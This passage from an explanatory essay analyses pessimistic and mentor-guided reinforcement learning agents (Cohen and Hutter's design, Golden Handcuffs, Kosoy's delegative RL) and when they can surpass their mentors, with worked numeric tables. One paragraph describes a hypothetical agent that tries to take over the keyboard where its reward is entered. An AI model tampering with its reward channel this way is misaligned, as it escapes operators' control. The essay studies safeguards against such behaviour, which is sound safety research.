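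The saving disappears as results come to depend on more of the history.

| The result of each choice depends on | Combinations to test | Fewest runs that include them all |
|---|---|---|
| The current action | 40 | 4 |
| The last two actions | 148 | 16 |
| The last three actions | 532 | 64 |
| The last five actions | 6,484 | 1,024 |
| Every action so far | 1,398,100 | 1,048,576 |

In the bottom row, the agent can't be sure about a plan until someone has carried out that exact plan, so it can never safely beat the mentor's best run. Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent both allow results to depend on the whole history. They can therefore represent dangers that build up over time, but they can also treat it as possible that ten harmless steps become disastrous in a new order.

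Even if a choice's result depends only on the current situation, the mentor still has to reach each situation. If a wrong choice ends the run, a mentor who chooses at random finishes the task about once in a million attempts, while one who keeps the choices that worked and varies only the next one finishes within 31. But the second mentor has then found the whole plan alone, so the agent has nothing left to combine.

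### How pessimism treats untested combinations

An agent that allows for whole histories can still combine runs if it gives little total weight to models in which untested combinations go wrong.

Suppose half of the posterior weight is on a model that treats the ten choices as independent, and the other half is spread evenly over models that each predict disaster after one particular plan. The probability of disaster for any untested plan is then about one in two million, so an agent that maximised expected reward would take the perfect plan.

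At β = 0.95, a pessimistic agent has to keep about 90% of the disaster models, so it rejects about 90% of the untested plans. The table shows how well it would probably do if it chose at random between models of equal weight.

| β | Untested plans for which the agent keeps no disaster model | Most likely number of right choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | All | 10 |
| 0.95 | About 105,000 | 9 |
| 0.999 | About 2,100 | 8 |
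| 0.99999 | About 21 | 6, by repeating the mentor's best run |

So the agent can still do better than its mentor at β = 0.999, but not at β = 0.99999. A worst-case planner considers whether a disaster occurs in any model it keeps, not how unlikely that model is. If the disaster models had a total weight of 1%, an agent at β = 0.95 could ignore them all and carry out the perfect plan. In this example, the agent can combine runs freely when the total weight of the disaster models is less than 1 − β.

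The Golden Handcuffs agent reacts differently because it averages over its models. With a penalty of L = 1,000, a one-in-two-million chance of disaster reduces a plan's value by about 0.0005. The perfect plan earns 0.4 more per choice than a run with six right choices, so the agent takes it. With L = 1,000,000, the expected loss is almost 0.5, which exceeds the 0.4 gain, so the agent stays with the mentor's best run.

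In both designs, events with simple descriptions cause more trouble than particular sequences of actions. Listing ten actions takes 20 bits, so a model that predicts disaster after one specific plan should have little prior weight. But "a run has got more than six choices right" is a short description that covers every record-breaking run. If the designers set β or L high enough to protect against all events with descriptions of that length, the agent won't be the first to break its mentor's record. At lower settings it may be the first, but there is less protection against disasters that are equally easy to describe.

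### Patterns that people miss

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent would significantly outperform some mentors. An agent with almost no pessimism acts on its single most probable world-model. They consider this behavior close to optimal by definition. People don't act optimally, so such an agent should outperform them on most tasks. A more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a person, unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases.

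Cohen and Hutter then ask how often people fail to notice and use patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed. They hesitantly answer "very often." A 99% pessimistic agent could use many of these patterns. They offer this as motivation for their work and don't claim to have proved it.

The argument is convincing when the agent can exploit a pattern using only familiar actions. Suppose a driver has often taken both the main road and the river road but hasn't noticed that the main road is slow on mornings after a football match. An agent with the same record could learn to take the river road on those mornings, and would then do better than the driver without trying anything new.

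The case for the agent surpassing the mentor's exploration is much weaker where using a learned pattern requires a new kind of action. Suppose the agent has learned from a water gauge when a ford is shallow, but nobody has ever driven across it. The agent is 99.9% sure of the pattern, but a fraction x of that weight belongs to models in which the ford is shallow and the first crossing still ends in disaster. An agent at β = 0.99 can ignore all the disaster models only if 0.999 × (1 − x) is more than 0.99, so x must be below about 0.9%. Watching the gauge for longer doesn't reduce x, because the disaster models make the same predictions as the other models with this pattern about everything except the crossing.

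The assumption that performance won't drop suddenly also fails in simple cases. In the example with models A and B, the agent's reward falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as soon as β reaches 0.9. The starting point is doubtful too, because an agent that follows its most probable model can be wrong about actions that nobody has tried.

Cohen was more cautious in the forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, writing that the agent might never become particularly superhuman when β is large enough to make it safe. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, was unsure whether any method that ignores what people value could be both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

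### Success of a new kind

Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent can't achieve an outcome that requires more skill than its mentors have. Their theorem supports this only for outcomes with short enough descriptions for the chosen penalty, so it doesn't rule out outcomes with longer descriptions.

This limit doesn't contradict the argument from missed patterns, because choosing the faster road every morning doesn't require doing anything unprecedented. But over a year it might produce a total that no driver has reached, and "the yearly total has passed the old record" is a simple event. If the penalty is very large, the agent might have to give up some of its advantage as it approaches the record.

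The limit is useful because an agent can also get more reward than any mentor by interfering with how people measure reward. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent with two hypotheses, one that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and another that it depends on which numbers somebody enters at a keyboard. Both fit the data so far, and an agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard hypothesis would try to take over the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses expects a takeover to displease the operators, so the worst-case reward it assigns to a takeover is low. Cohen thought this protection would need a much lower β than the safety theorem needs for an event such as everybody's death. If he is right, designers could choose a β that prevents takeovers and still lets the agent succeed in new ways, but nobody has shown that such a β exists.

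Mentor exploration can allow the agent to surpass the mentor at something the mentor has already tried. Once a mentor has crossed a ford, models that predict disaster at the first crossing lose all their weight. The agent may then become far better than the mentor at choosing when to cross. But somebody still has to think of crossing the ford and judge the attempt safe.

### Limits set by the mentor's beliefs

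According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy's earlier design, in which only the advisor sees the reward, required the optimal action to be the one the advisor was most likely to choose. Such an advisor can still waste many steps. Suppose one action leads to a trap, one earns nothing and one earns 1. An advisor who almost never enters the trap, but picks the rewarding action only slightly more often than the useless one, might collect little more than half of the possible reward. The agent can observe which action the advisor chooses most often, then take it every time and collect nearly all of the reward.

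This result assumes the advisor in some sense knows the true environment. Another version covers an advisor who has only beliefs about it. The agent then learns to do about as well as possible according to those beliefs, provided that they are well calibrated under the agent's own prior. The agent can correct the advisor's lapses and learn from new observations, but it isn't guaranteed to correct a false belief that nobody tests.

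Suppose the driver gives the bridge a 10% chance of being safe. Crossing earns 0.9 if the bridge is safe and 0 if it is not, so by her beliefs crossing is worth 0.09, compared with 0.7 for the usual road. The agent meets the guarantee by staying on the road forever, even if the bridge is safe. If she instead gives the bridge a 90% chance of being safe, crossing is worth 0.81, and the agent may cross and still meet the guarantee even if the bridge is about to collapse.

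This may be the best that anyone can promise, because the "Heaven or Hell" problem has no solution if neither the agent nor the advisor knows which action leads to Heaven and which to Hell. If the advisor is also the designer, the best agent the designer could expect to build is one that does as well as possible by the designer's beliefs. Exploration can raise this limit by changing those beliefs, but only through trials that the mentor already considers worth the risk.

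Critics of the design doubted that a suitable advisor exists. An advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so in a situation the agent has created. For example, if the agent were building a nuclear reactor and handed over control halfway through, an advisor who didn't understand reactors might choose a disastrous action. One proposed remedy is for the advisor to keep a diary explaining each decision. The agent would learn to keep the diary too. Since the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without reading an explanation first, the agent wouldn't either.

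The critics replied that this amounts to requiring the agent to be transparent. It also restricts the agent to plans the advisor could follow once they were explained, though this is much looser than restricting it to plans the advisor could have invented.

### When the agent can surpass its mentor

The answer depends on what the mentor tested, how the agent's world-models treat new combinations, and how much protection the designers want.

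| What the agent is trying to beat | Yes, if | No, if |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor's average | The mentor's choices vary, and the agent can see which ones work better and repeat them safely | The mentor always makes the same choice, or chooses well using information that the agent lacks |
| The mentor's best run | The mentor has tested every part of the better plan, and models in which the new combination fails have a total weight below 1 − β | Results depend on the whole history, or β or L is high enough to make the agent avoid setting a new record |
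| The kinds of thing the mentor has tried | The new outcome takes many bits to describe, or a mentor achieves it first | The outcome has a short description, β or L is high, and no mentor considers it worth trying |
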